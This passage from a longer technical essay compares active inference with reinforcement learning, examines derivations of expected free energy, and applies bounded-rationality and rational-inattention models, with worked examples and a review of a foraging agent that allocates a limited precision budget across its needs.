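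An agent is Bellman optimal if no other rule for choosing actions would earn more expected reward from any state at any time. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard active inference scheme guarantees this only for plans of one step. The scheme scores fixed sequences of actions and adds up the weights of all the sequences that share a first move, including those the agent would abandon once it saw where that move had led. In the maze, the fixed sequence "look, then go left" goes left even after the cue has shown right, so the arm it ends in has an expected payoff of zero. Sophisticated inference, the recursive version from the previous section, counts only the best continuation after each possible result. It is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps, and the proof extends to agents that cannot see the state directly.

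A second translation, control as inference, comes from within reinforcement learning. Sergey Levine set it out in a 2018 tutorial. The designer adds an imaginary event, "success", whose probability rises exponentially with reward. The agent then supposes that it has succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. For the one-move maze with c = 2, success can have a probability of 1 after a win, 0.135 after a look at the cue and 0.018 after a loss. Entering an arm then leads to success with probability 0.509. If the three moves were equally likely beforehand, the agent infers an 88 per cent probability that it entered one of the arms.

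But all three moves have the same average reward. The inference favours the arms because assuming success also means assuming good luck. The usual remedy is to infer the agent's actions but keep the probabilities of the world's responses fixed, which makes the three moves equal again.

Beren Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), distinguishes control as inference from active inference by where each puts the agent's goals. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and brings in goals by conditioning on success, whereas active inference puts the goals into the model, which then predicts what the agent would like to happen. When Millidge extends both frameworks to cover the same problems, one of the main remaining differences is that active inference rewards information gain. *Active Inference or Control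 as Inference?* (2020) goes further and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control under partial observation.

Given these results, it matters little that active inference needs no explicit reward function. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes this feature of the approach, but its model includes a distribution over preferred future observations, and the logarithm of that distribution serves the same purpose as a reward function.

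*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* also claims that active inference is universal, meaning that any reinforcement learner that meets the paper's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some model and some preferences. One assumption is that the agent responds deterministically to its surroundings when they are described in enough detail. The claim may well be true, but it makes it harder to argue that active inference explains a behaviour better than reinforcement learning does. If every such reinforcement learner matches some active inference agent, then seeing an agent become focused is no evidence about which of the two it is. Evidence has to come from particular agents, like those in the table, whose preferences and plan lengths the designer fixed beforehand.

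### What an objective over beliefs adds

The best argument for a real difference is that the two agents assign value to different things. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the contrast between scoring beliefs and scoring states. A standard learner assigns a single value to standing at the junction, whereas an agent with beliefs, with c = 2, values it at 1.6 if it knows the correct side and at zero if it has no idea.

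They conclude that conventional learning cannot produce curiosity, writing that "one cannot learn to be curious". How much an observation will teach an agent depends on what the agent already believes, so the right response to the same observation changes as the agent learns.

This is a good argument against a learner that attaches values only to what it currently sees, and the stated target is model-free reinforcement learning. It doesn't work against the belief-state planner. When that planner becomes sure of the side, looking at the cue loses its value because the planner's belief has changed, while the function from beliefs to values stays the same. Since past actions and observations determine what the agent should believe, a learner with enough memory could approximate the same function from experience.

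Having an explicit model distinguishes active inference from reinforcement learning even less, because model-based reinforcement learners have one too. Friston and colleagues add a third kind of information gain to salience and novelty, which is information about the model's structure. A designer could give a reinforcement learner bonuses for all three, but would have to think of adding them.

The two agents still differ in how they value information they can't use. On its last move, the active inference rat would give up as much as 0.325 nats of expected preference to look at a perfect cue instead of entering an arm, because it would learn that much more from the cue. A planner that counts only reward would give up nothing. An experimenter could measure this difference by offering an agent information that arrives too late to affect any choice. Wanting such information could be sensible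 if the agent will face similar mazes later, but then a planner with a long enough horizon would want it too.

### Where the information term comes from

If curiosity followed from the free-energy principle, active inference would explain something that reinforcement learning has to add. The traditional argument that it does follow is that an agent must minimise its free energy, so when it plans it must minimise its future free energy, and since it doesn't know what it will observe, it must minimise its expected future free energy.

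Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked this argument and found that it leads somewhere else. The complexity term in variational free energy charges the agent for changing its beliefs, which is sensible in perception. But when one carries the formula forward to observations that the agent hasn't made yet, the same charge counts against plans that would change its beliefs. Other things equal, it would cost the rat 0.693 nats to look at a perfect cue and nothing to look at a coin flip. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future, and show that it discourages exploration. Its relation to the usual score is

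G = (free energy of the future) − (information gain)

so the curiosity comes from the subtraction. They offer a replacement that measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This keeps the drive to explore and has a clearer rationale, though it is a new starting point and does not follow from free energy either. They also warn that their conclusions might not carry over to the continuous-time versions of the theory.

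*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) offers a different defence, based on physics. It studies the most likely paths of certain idealised systems, which it calls conservative particles, and finds that they will look as if they maximise information gain while minimising cost. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this idealisation requires random fluctuations to be vanishingly small, so that an observation loses almost no information about the state. In a maze like that, the arms and the cue would never mislead, so an arm would reveal the correct side as fully as the cue does, and the one-move rat would have no reason to look first. Most of the interesting choices in the hand-worked maze depend on noise that this derivation leaves out.

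Champion and colleagues also examine whether four formulas for expected free energy from the literature define the same quantity. They find two candidates for a basic definition. The first is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the form used in the hand-worked rat example. All four formulas follow from it, but nobody has rigorously justified it as a starting point. The second, risk over states plus ambiguity, has a justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. However, only two of the formulas follow from it, and the one that splits the score into information gain and preference is not among them.

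Moving between the formulas also restricts what an agent may prefer. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states, each of which produces its typical observation 60 per cent of the time. A designer who wants the agent to prefer one observation with probability 0.8 would have to give the two states preferences of 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. The hand-worked rat has the same problem. It prefers rewards to losses by about 55 to 1, but no position in the maze produces rewards over losses at better than 9 to 1, so no preference over states matches its preference over observations. Champion and colleagues say that such agents still function, and the rat does too, but we can't assume that it would act the same under a different formula.

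The most recent derivations add factors called epistemic priors to the agent's model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, uses this approach, and Nuijten and de Vries (2026) describe the factors in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*. One factor favours plans that could lead to many different states. Another favours states that produce clear observations, so a perfect cue gets a weight of 1 and a cue with κ = 0.75 gets about 0.57. A third favours observations that would be informative about the model's parameters. With these factors, minimising ordinary variational free energy yields the expected free energy of the plans, plus a complexity term.

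This is progress, because planning and perception now use one objective. But the epistemic priors were chosen so that the information terms would appear. The derivation therefore shows that a free-energy minimiser can be curious, but neither it nor the other results show that it must be. In that sense, designers add curiosity by hand, much as a reinforcement learning engineer does, although they now have several principled places to add it.

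Nuijten and de Vries also tested the effect of curiosity alone. In their Reactivity Maze, the goal is one of two locations on a ring of five. Visiting a cue reveals which one, but then moves the agent to a random location. The reward is 1 at the right goal, −1 at a wrong location and 0.33 at a safe exit. They ran six planners for 100 episodes each. The two planners without an information term never visited the cue. One always took the safe exit, and the other found the right goal 44 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. A planner with epistemic priors visited the cue every time and succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes, and sophisticated inference succeeded in 95 per cent.

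In one condition, the planner still sought information but could not make its later actions depend on what it found. It visited the cue in every episode but reached the goal in only 1 per cent of them. So seeking information helps only if the plan includes different actions for different findings, as the belief-state planner's plans do by design.

The paper argues that an agent also needs the information term. The evidence for this is weaker, because none of the six planners was a reward maximiser that planned properly over beliefs. Such a planner would expect a reward of 1 from using the cue, 0.33 from the exit and 0 from guessing, so it would visit the cue for the reward alone. The reward-driven planner that guessed seems to have ignored the cue because of how its equations are written. They let its later actions depend on the true goal whether or not the plan included a visit to the cue,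 so a visit had nothing to add. Q-MDP made the same mistake in Kouw's maze.

### Byrnes's objections and Leventov's reply

Some critics think the whole framework is a distraction. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, made this case in his post "Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle". Leventov answered him section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*.

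Byrnes objects that the principle applies equally to bacteria and people, so it is a poor starting point for understanding how human brains work. He says every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it. Leventov replies that this generality is valuable, especially for reasoning about future AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. He also cites DishBrain, an experiment whose designers drew on active inference. In it, neurons grown in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong within five minutes.

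Byrnes is mostly right on this point about the principle, which Friston himself says can't be falsified. The DishBrain result would favour active inference only if a rival theory had predicted that the neurons would not learn. The objection is much weaker against models of specific agents, because they make different predictions. A one-move active inference rat ignores a cue with κ = 0.75, whereas a belief-state planner uses it.

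The other main objection is about belief and desire. Byrnes imagines a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. One can say that the lizard's brain rewards it for getting closer to a comfortable temperature, or that the lizard "predicts" a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Byrnes thinks the second description adds confusion and no benefit. He also argues that revising a prediction and changing the world can't be the same algorithm, because we can see what the right prediction would have been after one fails, but not which action would have been better after one fails.

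Leventov answers that neither description of the lizard is more normal than the other, and that scientists should use whichever predicts its behaviour better. He prefers active inference because it includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case and, he says, the reverse is not true. On the two algorithms, he points out that perception exists to guide action, so it makes sense to study them as one system.

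That last reply doesn't really answer the objection, since two algorithms can work closely together and still be different. Byrnes's point about missing feedback is sound for an agent that learns by trial and error. An agent with a model can make up for the missing feedback by computing what its other options would have led to, though only as accurately as the model allows. The complaint about confusing belief with desire also has some basis in the literature. Champion and colleagues note that older papers often used the same symbol for an agent's preferences and its expectations, and sometimes treated them as the same thing. In the T-maze example, the rat's preferences and expectations are separate.

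Leventov concedes that he finds the step from the free-energy principle to active inference unconvincing as the literature presents it. He prefers to regard active inference as a theory of agency that the principle only inspired. On that view, the principle does not have to explain where an agent's preferences come from. Active inference assumes them, just as reinforcement learning assumes a reward function.

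## An agent with a cost on information: when a limit produces focus

The agents in the maze had blurry cues and short plans, but none of them were penalised for the information they used to choose an action. Theories of bounded rationality deal with agents that lack the resources to find the best action. One branch measures this limit in bits or nats, so we can calculate how a tighter limit affects an agent whose goals stay the same.

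### The price of departing from a habit

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun set out this approach in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011). In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The theory leaves out the cost of finding the best action, which Ortega and Braun subtract from expected utility. They justify this through thermodynamics, because every real decision-maker is a physical system and can process information only through a physical process.

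Their agent has a default distribution p0, which describes what it would do without thinking. After thinking, it acts according to the distribution p that maximises

(the average of U under p) − (1/β) × KL[p || p0]

Here U is the utility of each action, the divergence measures how far the agent departs from its default, and 1/β is the price per nat. The solution is

p\*(a) = p0(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, we can substitute U from this solution into the objective, which becomes (1/β)(ln Z − KL[p || p\*]). The divergence is never negative, so the best the agent can do is to make it zero by choosing p = p\*.

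Suppose someone habitually orders coffee 80 per cent of the time and tea 20 per cent, and today tea would be better by one unit of utility. At β = 0, they can't think the choice through, so they order tea 20 per cent of the time. At β = 1 they order it 40 per cent of the time, and at β = 3, 83 per cent. As β grows without limit, the share approaches 100 per cent. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) proves both limits and calls the one at β = 0 "pure habit".

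With a fixed default, a tighter limit makes behaviour less responsive to the goal. β and U appear in the formula only as a product, so making tea ten times more valuable has the same effect as making thinking take a tenth of the effort. Nobody could tell from the orders alone whether this person cares little about drinks or finds it hard to think about them.

Finding the best trade-off is itself an optimisation problem, possibly a harder one than the original. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, raise this problem of infinite regress and suggest treating the formula as a description of behaviour, which need not match any calculation inside the agent. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a procedure that fits this reading. The agent draws options at random from its default and accepts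 each with a probability that depends on that option's utility, stopping once it accepts one.

In the drinks example, the person could always accept tea when it comes to mind and accept coffee with probability e^(−β). Their choices then follow the formula exactly, without their ever calculating a divergence. They consider about two drinks on average at β = 1 and about four at β = 3. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar search over a million options and found that effort rose roughly in proportion to β, while each increase brought a smaller gain in utility.

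Gottwald and Braun's other reservation is harder to answer. The divergence depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so it can represent one resource, such as time. Working out how an agent should trade time against memory or energy requires further assumptions about how the agent works.

### Two quantities called free energy

Ortega and Braun's objective is also called a free energy because, like the Helmholtz free energy in thermodynamics, it combines an average with an entropy-like term. Variational free energy has the same general form, and one can be converted into the other by algebra. Gottwald and Braun nevertheless argue that the two are "inherently distinct". Ortega and Braun's objective weighs the benefit of a choice against the information processing it requires, while variational free energy measures how badly a belief fits a reference, such as the product of a prior and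 a likelihood.

In the first section's example, a tea drinker's belief that the tea was hot should fall from 0.9 to two thirds on seeing no steam. Gottwald and Braun note that the bounded-rational formula also yields Bayes' rule, with the log probability of the observation as the utility and the earlier belief as the default. That happens at β = 1. If we double the penalty on information, so that β is 0.5, the tea drinker's belief falls only to 0.81.

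A belief of 0.81 is the best one for this person under Ortega and Braun's standard, which counts the effort of revising. Variational free energy (F) leaves that effort out. F is 1.36 at 0.81 and falls to 1.31 at two thirds, so by that measure 0.81 is a mistake and the person should keep revising. Standard active inference therefore contains no limit on bandwidth unless the designer adds one.

Designers who restrict an agent's beliefs to simplify the calculation often treat each hidden state as independent of the one before it. Gottwald and Braun found in simulations that agents with this restriction could fail to behave in a goal-directed way even in a simple grid world. So this limit, which is common in active inference models, can make an agent less focused on its goal.

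The softmax rule for choosing plans comes closer to a penalty on information. It chooses plans with probability proportional to e^(−G), as the bounded-rational formula does when the utility is −G, every plan is equally likely by default, and β is 1. At that setting, the one-move rat that sampled its moves went to a perfect cue 41 per cent of the time. At β = 10 it would go there 93 per cent of the time. The softmax can therefore be read as a limit on how much the rat's scores can influence its actions. But this limit comes from the choice rule, so agents that always take the best plan don't have it.

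*Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration* (2026) draws a related distinction between precision, which in active inference controls how strongly signals affect an agent's beliefs as they form, and a bottleneck between inference and action, which limits how much of those beliefs can inform its choice. The paper argues that an agent compressing its beliefs at this bottleneck should keep the details that would change the consequences of its choice, even if other details would describe the world more accurately.

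### Dividing a few bits among three tasks

A limit on attention can produce focus when some details have greater consequences than others. Suppose the driver in the earlier example, who talks while driving, is tracking the road, the conversation and the radio, and that each is an independent uncertain number with a bell-curve distribution. The stakes, meaning the expected loss from ignoring each one, are 16 for the road, 4 for the conversation and 1 for the radio. They depend on both how much errors matter and how uncertain the driver is to begin with.

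For a bell curve, each bit of information can at best cut the expected squared error to a quarter. The loss on each task is therefore

loss = stake × 2^(−2 × bits)

A little more information reduces loss most where the remaining loss is largest, so the driver should use it there. The whole first bit goes to the road and reduces its loss from 16 to 4. The road and the conversation now have equal losses, so the driver should divide further bits equally between them until both losses reach 1, which takes two more bits. After these three bits, the driver should divide any further information equally among the road, the conversation and the radio.

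| Total bits | Road | Conversation | Radio | Total loss | Loss if split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.31 |

Information theorists call this solution reverse water-filling. Fulton (2017) derives it in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems* as a special case of a solution for any number of quantities, including correlated ones. He also proves that the agent never attends to fewer quantities as its capacity grows.

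The table, read from the bottom up, shows how a limit produces focus. All three drivers have the same stakes, but the driver with six bits follows everything, the driver with three ignores the radio, and the driver with one ignores both the radio and the conversation.

Suppose the driver has three bits and reaches a junction, where the stake on the road rises from 16 to 256. The driver should now give all three bits to the road, and the conversation drops from one bit to none.

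This depends on the driver having a fixed capacity. Fulton also solves the problem for an agent that can take in as much information as it likes, with a fixed penalty per bit. If the penalty were set so that this driver took in three bits before the junction, the driver would now take in four bits about the road and still one about the conversation. When something becomes urgent, an agent with a penalty takes in more information, while an agent with a fixed capacity has to take in less about something else. The driver who falls silent looks more like the agent with a fixed capacity.

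### What the narrowing depends on

As with the two cups of tea, the limit produces focus only if the stakes are unequal. If each of the three tasks had a stake of 7, the best use of one bit would be to split it equally among them, for a loss of 13.2, compared with 15.75 if one task got the whole bit. A small difference in stakes produces little focus. With stakes of 16 for the road and 4 for the conversation, the driver gives the whole first bit to the road, but if the stakes were 5 and 4, the conversation would get a share after only 0.16 bits.

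For a limit to produce focus, the first bit spent on each task must also have a finite benefit. Suppose instead that the loss is the stake divided by the number of bits, so that ignoring a task causes an infinite loss. The best allocation is then proportional to the square roots of the stakes, which gives 4/7 of the bits to the road, 2/7 to the conversation and 1/7 to the radio. A tighter limit shrinks all three shares in proportion, so the driver never ignores the radio entirely.

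An agent can focus on one task even when the stakes are equal, if switching to each task uses a fixed amount of its capacity. Suppose the driver must use half a bit to switch to each task, before learning anything useful, and that all three stakes are again 7. With one bit, the driver should pick a single task, because switching to two would use the whole bit. With two bits the driver should follow two tasks, and with four bits all three. Since the stakes are equal, it makes no difference which task the driver starts with, and an observer might mistake an arbitrary choice for a strong preference.

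With the original stakes, the same switching cost narrows the driver's attention further. The conversation now gets attention only once the driver has about 2.8 bits, instead of just over one. Fulton's solution doesn't include a switching cost, so it probably understates how single-minded an agent should be when there is one.

Counting the things an agent attends to can also be misleading when its goals combine several quantities. Fulton discusses an example from the economist Christopher Sims in which an agent only needs to know the sum of several independent quantities, so it processes information so that its errors about them tend to cancel out. Someone who watches two bank accounts only to keep the total above zero, for example, is effectively tracking one number. They would do the same with unlimited capacity, so the focus here comes from the goal.

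### Rational inattention and the options nobody considers

Economists have used models like these for more than two decades under the name rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) models people whose actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. He was interested in why prices and other economic quantities respond slowly to news. In *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*, Sims (2010) describes the theory as at an early stage but promising as a single explanation for several kinds of delay in the economy.

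*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) extends Ortega and Braun's agent by letting it choose its default behaviour as well as its departures from that default. The best default is the agent's average behaviour across all the situations it meets. The average divergence from this default then equals the mutual information between the situation and the action, so the agent is penalised only for making its actions depend on its situation.

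An agent with this cost often rules out some options altogether. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, show how this produces a consideration set, which is marketing researchers' term for the options a shopper seriously considers. In their simplest case, exactly one of several products is good, and the shopper has a prior probability that each product is the good one. The shopper should consider only products whose prior probability is above a cutoff, which depends on the cost of information.

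They work through an example in which a shopper chooses among ten products. One is good and worth 1, and the others are worth nothing. Each product is 80 per cent as likely to be good as the one before. If information costs 1 per nat, the shopper considers only the three products most likely to be good. Their formulas imply that the shopper buys these 54, 32 and 14 per cent of the time, and that whichever one the shopper buys has a 31 per cent chance of being good. There is a 45 per cent chance that the good product is among the seven the shopper ignores, but checking them would cost more than it is worth.

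We can apply the same calculation to a rat in a two-armed maze. Suppose the rat is 80 per cent sure the reward is on the left, and the correct arm is worth one unit more than the wrong one. If information costs more than about 0.72 units per nat, the rat should go left every time without checking. Below that cost, it should gather some information and sometimes go right. If it thought the arms equally likely, it would gather some information at any finite cost.

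Tightening the limit can also bring back an option that it had earlier removed. Caplin and colleagues also give a shopper a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. When information costs 1 per nat, the shopper considers all six and chooses the safe option mainly after finding that the risky ones are bad. At a cost of 2, finding out when all five risky options are bad is no longer worthwhile, so the shopper stops choosing the safe one. At 20, the shopper considers the safe option again, this time because choosing it avoids thinking, and at 30 it is the only option left. An experimenter who compared only the costs of 2 and 20 could easily conclude that tightening the limit widens the choice.

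The options in that example have independent values. When the values are correlated, a shopper may consider a product because it tends to be good when the others are bad, and no simple cutoff determines which products the shopper considers. In the published version of the paper, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) say that the consideration set can then be identified only by looking at all the options together.

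Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly like this. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) cites laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh in which participants' choices were broadly consistent with acquiring information optimally. That result allows for any form of information cost, and the evidence for the specific cost in these formulas is weaker. Caplin, Dean and Leahy, in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, treat it as an ideal and list known departures from it, including context effects and a weak response to incentives. If people respond weakly to incentives, their attention should change less with the stakes than the table for the driver suggests.

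### Where the goals come from

In all these models, the utilities or stakes represent the agent's goals, and the limit only determines which goals affect its behaviour. If the radio had a stake of zero, the driver would give it no bits at any capacity. Similarly, if every drink had the same utility, the person would stick to their default whatever the penalty on information.

The coffee drinker's inclination toward coffee was in the default from the start, so the limit on thinking did not create a new goal. It only stopped the person from overriding the default. They mostly order coffee when their thinking is tightly limited, although tea has the higher utility today, and they switch to tea when the limit is lifted.

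The default may itself come from the cost of information. Suppose that coffee is better on 80 per cent of days and tea on the rest, and that the better drink is always worth one unit more. This is the same problem as the rat's, so if information costs more than 0.72 per nat, the best policy is to order coffee every day. The habit serves an ordinary wish for a good drink, though an observer might conclude that this person wants coffee for its own sake.

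Limits can also lead several agents to divide up a goal. Gottwald and Braun's 2018 paper studies groups of limited decision-makers that share one utility function. For a wide range of tasks and limits, the best arrangement was a hierarchy, in which units at the top direct each problem to specialists below. Each specialist chooses by a standard that comes from the shared utility function and the information costs of the steps that follow, though it might appear to have a narrow goal of its own because it handles only part of the task. Limits can thus create new means to an existing end, and something similar may happen inside reinforcement learners that have to compress information about their goals.

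A tight limit hides the goals that an agent isn't serving, so a limit that only selects among existing goals can seem to create them. With three bits, a driver who cares slightly about the radio behaves the same as one who doesn't care at all, since both use two bits for the road and one for the conversation. With six bits, only the first driver listens to the radio. An experimenter who wants to know an agent's goals therefore has to observe it under both tight and loose limits.

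These results are also not specific to active inference. Bhandari argues that a consumer, a neural network that compresses its input and a reinforcement learner that is penalised for using information are the same kind of channel with different budgets, although he claims this only for the mathematical model. An active inference agent with a precision budget should show the same pattern. Given the two cups of tea from the first section, with stakes of 16 and 4, it should give its first unit of precision entirely to the cup with the higher stakes. Simulations could test whether such an agent does this when it also has to move around and find food.

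## A foraging agent with a fixed budget of sensory precision

Active inference models of attention mostly give the agent a single target. For example, *An Active Inference Model of Covert and Overt Visual Attention* (Mišić, Koledić and colleagues, 2025) tests a simulated camera on the Posner cueing task, with a red sphere as the target. The model gives each pixel a precision, which is highest at a movable centre of attention and falls with distance. Over 200 trials of each kind, the model found the sphere faster on average when the cue was right, because the centre of attention had further to move after a wrong cue. Brown and Friston had given a similar description of the effect, in which an unexpected target forces the viewer to revise a precision setting. The model was also faster when the cue was a brief flash of the sphere than when it was a symbol. However, more than about 350 time steps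 after a flash, it became slower to find the sphere where the flash had been. People show a similar effect, although the designers had not built it into the model.

This model can move its attention, but no fixed total limits the precision across the image, and the model also adjusts the height of the peak. Mišić and colleagues leave scenes with several targets to future work. To see what an agent gives up by attending to one thing, we need several things that matter and a precision budget too small to cover them all.

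### Three needs on a small grid

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cape Town describe an agent of this kind in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. They built it on the premise that an animal has to rank its needs, because it can't attend to them all at once and can take only a few deliberate actions at a time. Their example is a person at a long lecture who feels a full bladder only when the lecture ends. They add that an animal can't simply lower the total of its needs, because one that escapes the flames in a burning building may still suffocate. The group's larger aim is to find out whether such an agent could have feelings, but the foraging results don't depend on the answer.

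In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) put the agent on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. The agent's hunger and thirst levels start full and fall by one each step, and it dies if either reaches zero. Food restores the hunger level and water restores the thirst level. Standing on water also lowers a third level, called suffocation, which recovers elsewhere and can't kill the agent. A trial lasts 60 steps and counts as a success only if the agent survives them all. Each run has 100 trials on the same layout, so the agent can learn where the food and water are and what its bodily signals mean.

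The agent has a noisy reading of each need, on a scale from 0 to 5. A fourth channel is inert, with a constant signal unrelated to any need. Each channel has a precision κ, which here is the probability that its reading is correct, not an inverse variance as it was for the cups of tea. A wrong reading is equally likely to be any of the other five levels. The four precisions can add up to at most 2.60.

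The uniform agent gives every channel 0.65. At every step, the attentive agent works out from its beliefs which need is furthest from full, then gives that need's channel 0.90 and the other three 0.567 each. A third, reversed agent uses the same split but gives 0.90 to the least urgent channel.

The designers wrote the rule for choosing a channel and the preference for being well fed and watered by hand. The experiment therefore tests whether focusing on an urgent need helps an agent with a limited budget, but not whether a limited budget makes an agent start to focus.

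### Survival under each allocation

Across 11 layouts, with 32 runs on each, the attentive agent survived 41.4 per cent of trials and the uniform agent 19.9 per cent. Even a planner that knew the true environment survived only about 66 per cent.

The two-to-one ratio depends on which layouts go into the average. On the five easiest, the attentive agent survived 69.6 per cent of trials, a lead of 29 percentage points. The uniform agent never survived on the medium layouts, and no agent survived on the hardest ones, where the farther resource is six squares away. We would expect this, since a need that starts at 5 and falls by one per step runs out before the agent can walk that far.

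The reversed agent did about 11 to 18 per cent worse than the uniform one (95 per cent interval). Grimbly and colleagues conclude that dividing the budget unevenly helps only when precision goes to a real need. In a smaller test, they tried other rules for choosing the need, including one that considered the available actions and one that was slower to switch. The agents using these rules all beat the uniform one, so the exact rule doesn't seem to matter much.

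However, the reversed agent is a harsher comparison than it sounds, because it probably gave most of its extra precision to the inert channel, which carries no information. That channel always has an urgency of zero, so it counts as the least urgent unless the agent is certain that some real need is fully met. In one analysis, the reversed agent's hunger channel had an average precision of 0.586, so it received the 0.90 only about 6 per cent of the time.

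### A fixed sum of precisions is not a fixed number of bits

The three agents have the same total precision but receive different amounts of information. If all six levels of a need are equally likely before a reading, a perfect reading carries 2.58 bits, one with κ = 0.90 carries 1.88, one with κ = 0.65 carries 0.84, and one with κ = 0.567 carries 0.59. Concentrating the budget on one need therefore adds 1.05 bits about that need and removes only 0.25 bits about each of the others.

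| Allocation | Precision on the three needs | Precision on the inert channel | Bits about the needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.51 |
| One need favoured | 0.90, 0.567, 0.567 | 0.567 | 3.07 |
| Inert channel favoured | 0.567, 0.567, 0.567 | 0.90 | 1.77 |

The attentive agent can get 22 per cent more information about its needs than the uniform agent, while an agent that favours the inert channel gets 29 per cent less. Survival rates follow the same order, so part of the attentive agent's advantage may come from having more information about its body overall, rather than about the right need at the right time.

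Concentrating this precision budget, unlike the one for the two cups of tea, helps even if all the needs matter equally, because each extra unit of κ above 0.65 provides more information than the last.

These totals are upper limits. The agent knows that hunger falls by one level per step, so it can often predict a reading, and a predictable reading carries less information. Still, the agent does receive extra information and doesn't just trust its readings more. The paper's supplement explains that κ controls both how often the simulated body sends a correct signal and how far the agent trusts it.

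### Evidence that tracking the need helps

Grimbly and colleagues also tested an agent that always favours hunger. By the calculation above, it can get the same 3.07 bits as the attentive agent. On the easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, both agents survived 83 per cent of the time, so following the most urgent need brought no visible benefit.

When the researchers alternated hunger and thirst as the main problem, the attentive agent outperformed the agent with a fixed focus on hunger by 23.5 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence that tracking needs helps, because both agents had the same budget and could get the same total information. However, a fixed focus on hunger is bound to do badly when thirst is the main problem half the time.

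An agent that favoured a randomly chosen need at each step would be a better control, since it would cover all three needs without tracking any of them. A second control could give each need 0.705 and the inert channel 0.485, which adds up to 2.60 and provides 3.07 bits without favouring any need. We could also remove the attentive agent's surplus information by giving its favoured need 0.90, the other two needs 0.45 each and the inert channel 0.80, which provides 2.51 bits. If the attentive agent kept most of its lead in these comparisons, extra information could not be the main reason for that lead.

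Grimbly and colleagues tried total budgets from 1.5 to 4.0, and the attentive agent led by 32 to 56 points at every budget. If focus helps because sensing is scarce, the lead should disappear at 4.0, when the uniform agent can read every channel perfectly. But the uniform agent got worse at high budgets, so these results may not show whether scarcity explains the lead.

At that budget, the attentive agent still gave its favoured channel 0.90 while its other channels reached 1.0, so its most urgent need now had the least reliable signal. It could get 7.05 bits about its needs, compared with the uniform agent's 7.75. Neither tracking nor extra information explains why the attentive agent was ahead. Grimbly and colleagues suggest that the uniform agent commits too strongly to its plans when its precision is high. According to the supplement, this uniform agent also ran on an older implementation,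 so the two agents may have differed in other ways. The sweep can't show how a tighter budget changes behaviour.

The low end has the opposite problem, because tightening the budget in this design also widens the difference in information between the agents. With a total of 1.5, concentrating the budget provides 1.89 bits about the needs, while spreading it evenly provides only 0.54.

### Precision in the planner works like a preference

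The agent uses κ both to update its beliefs and to evaluate plans, and Grimbly and colleagues tested the two uses separately. When they gave the planner uniform precisions but let the beliefs use the selective ones, survival fell by 20 points, about half the benefit of selective precision. When they gave the beliefs uniform precisions and the planner selective ones, the agent survived 86.5 per cent of trials on the easy layouts, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full version. Selective precision in the beliefs therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary, but the sample was smaller and the intervals overlapped, so the result doesn't show that it does harm.

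The reason may lie in how the planner scores its options. The paper's main text describes the full expected free energy, but according to the supplement, the reported runs left out information gain. The planner simply averages its log preferences over the readings it expects. Suppose a plan would leave thirst at some level. The planner expects the correct reading with probability κ and each of the five wrong ones with probability (1 − κ)/5. If we work out the average, it equals a constant plus the log preference for the correct reading, multiplied by

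weight = (6κ − 1)/5

Precisions of 0.567, 0.65 and 0.90 give weights of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.88. So when the attentive agent favours thirst, its planner weights thirst almost twice as heavily as hunger. In this planner, attending to a need has the same effect as a stronger preference for relieving it, at least if the likelihood has exactly the form the paper defines.

This suggests another reason the reversed agent fails. While it favours the inert channel, all its real needs have a weight of 0.48. The agent chooses among plans at random, with better plans more likely, so lower weights make a bad plan more likely. It would be at a disadvantage even if it knew its bodily state perfectly. The weights also fit Grimbly and colleagues' explanation for the uniform agent's trouble at high budgets, because perfect precision raises every weight to 1 and makes the agent commit more strongly.

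The planner would work the same way in a reinforcement learner that planned over beliefs and received these log preferences as rewards. Grimbly and colleagues say they chose active inference partly because precision is already a basic quantity in it. They did not compare it with a reinforcement learner, so the study doesn't show that active inference is needed to explain the result.

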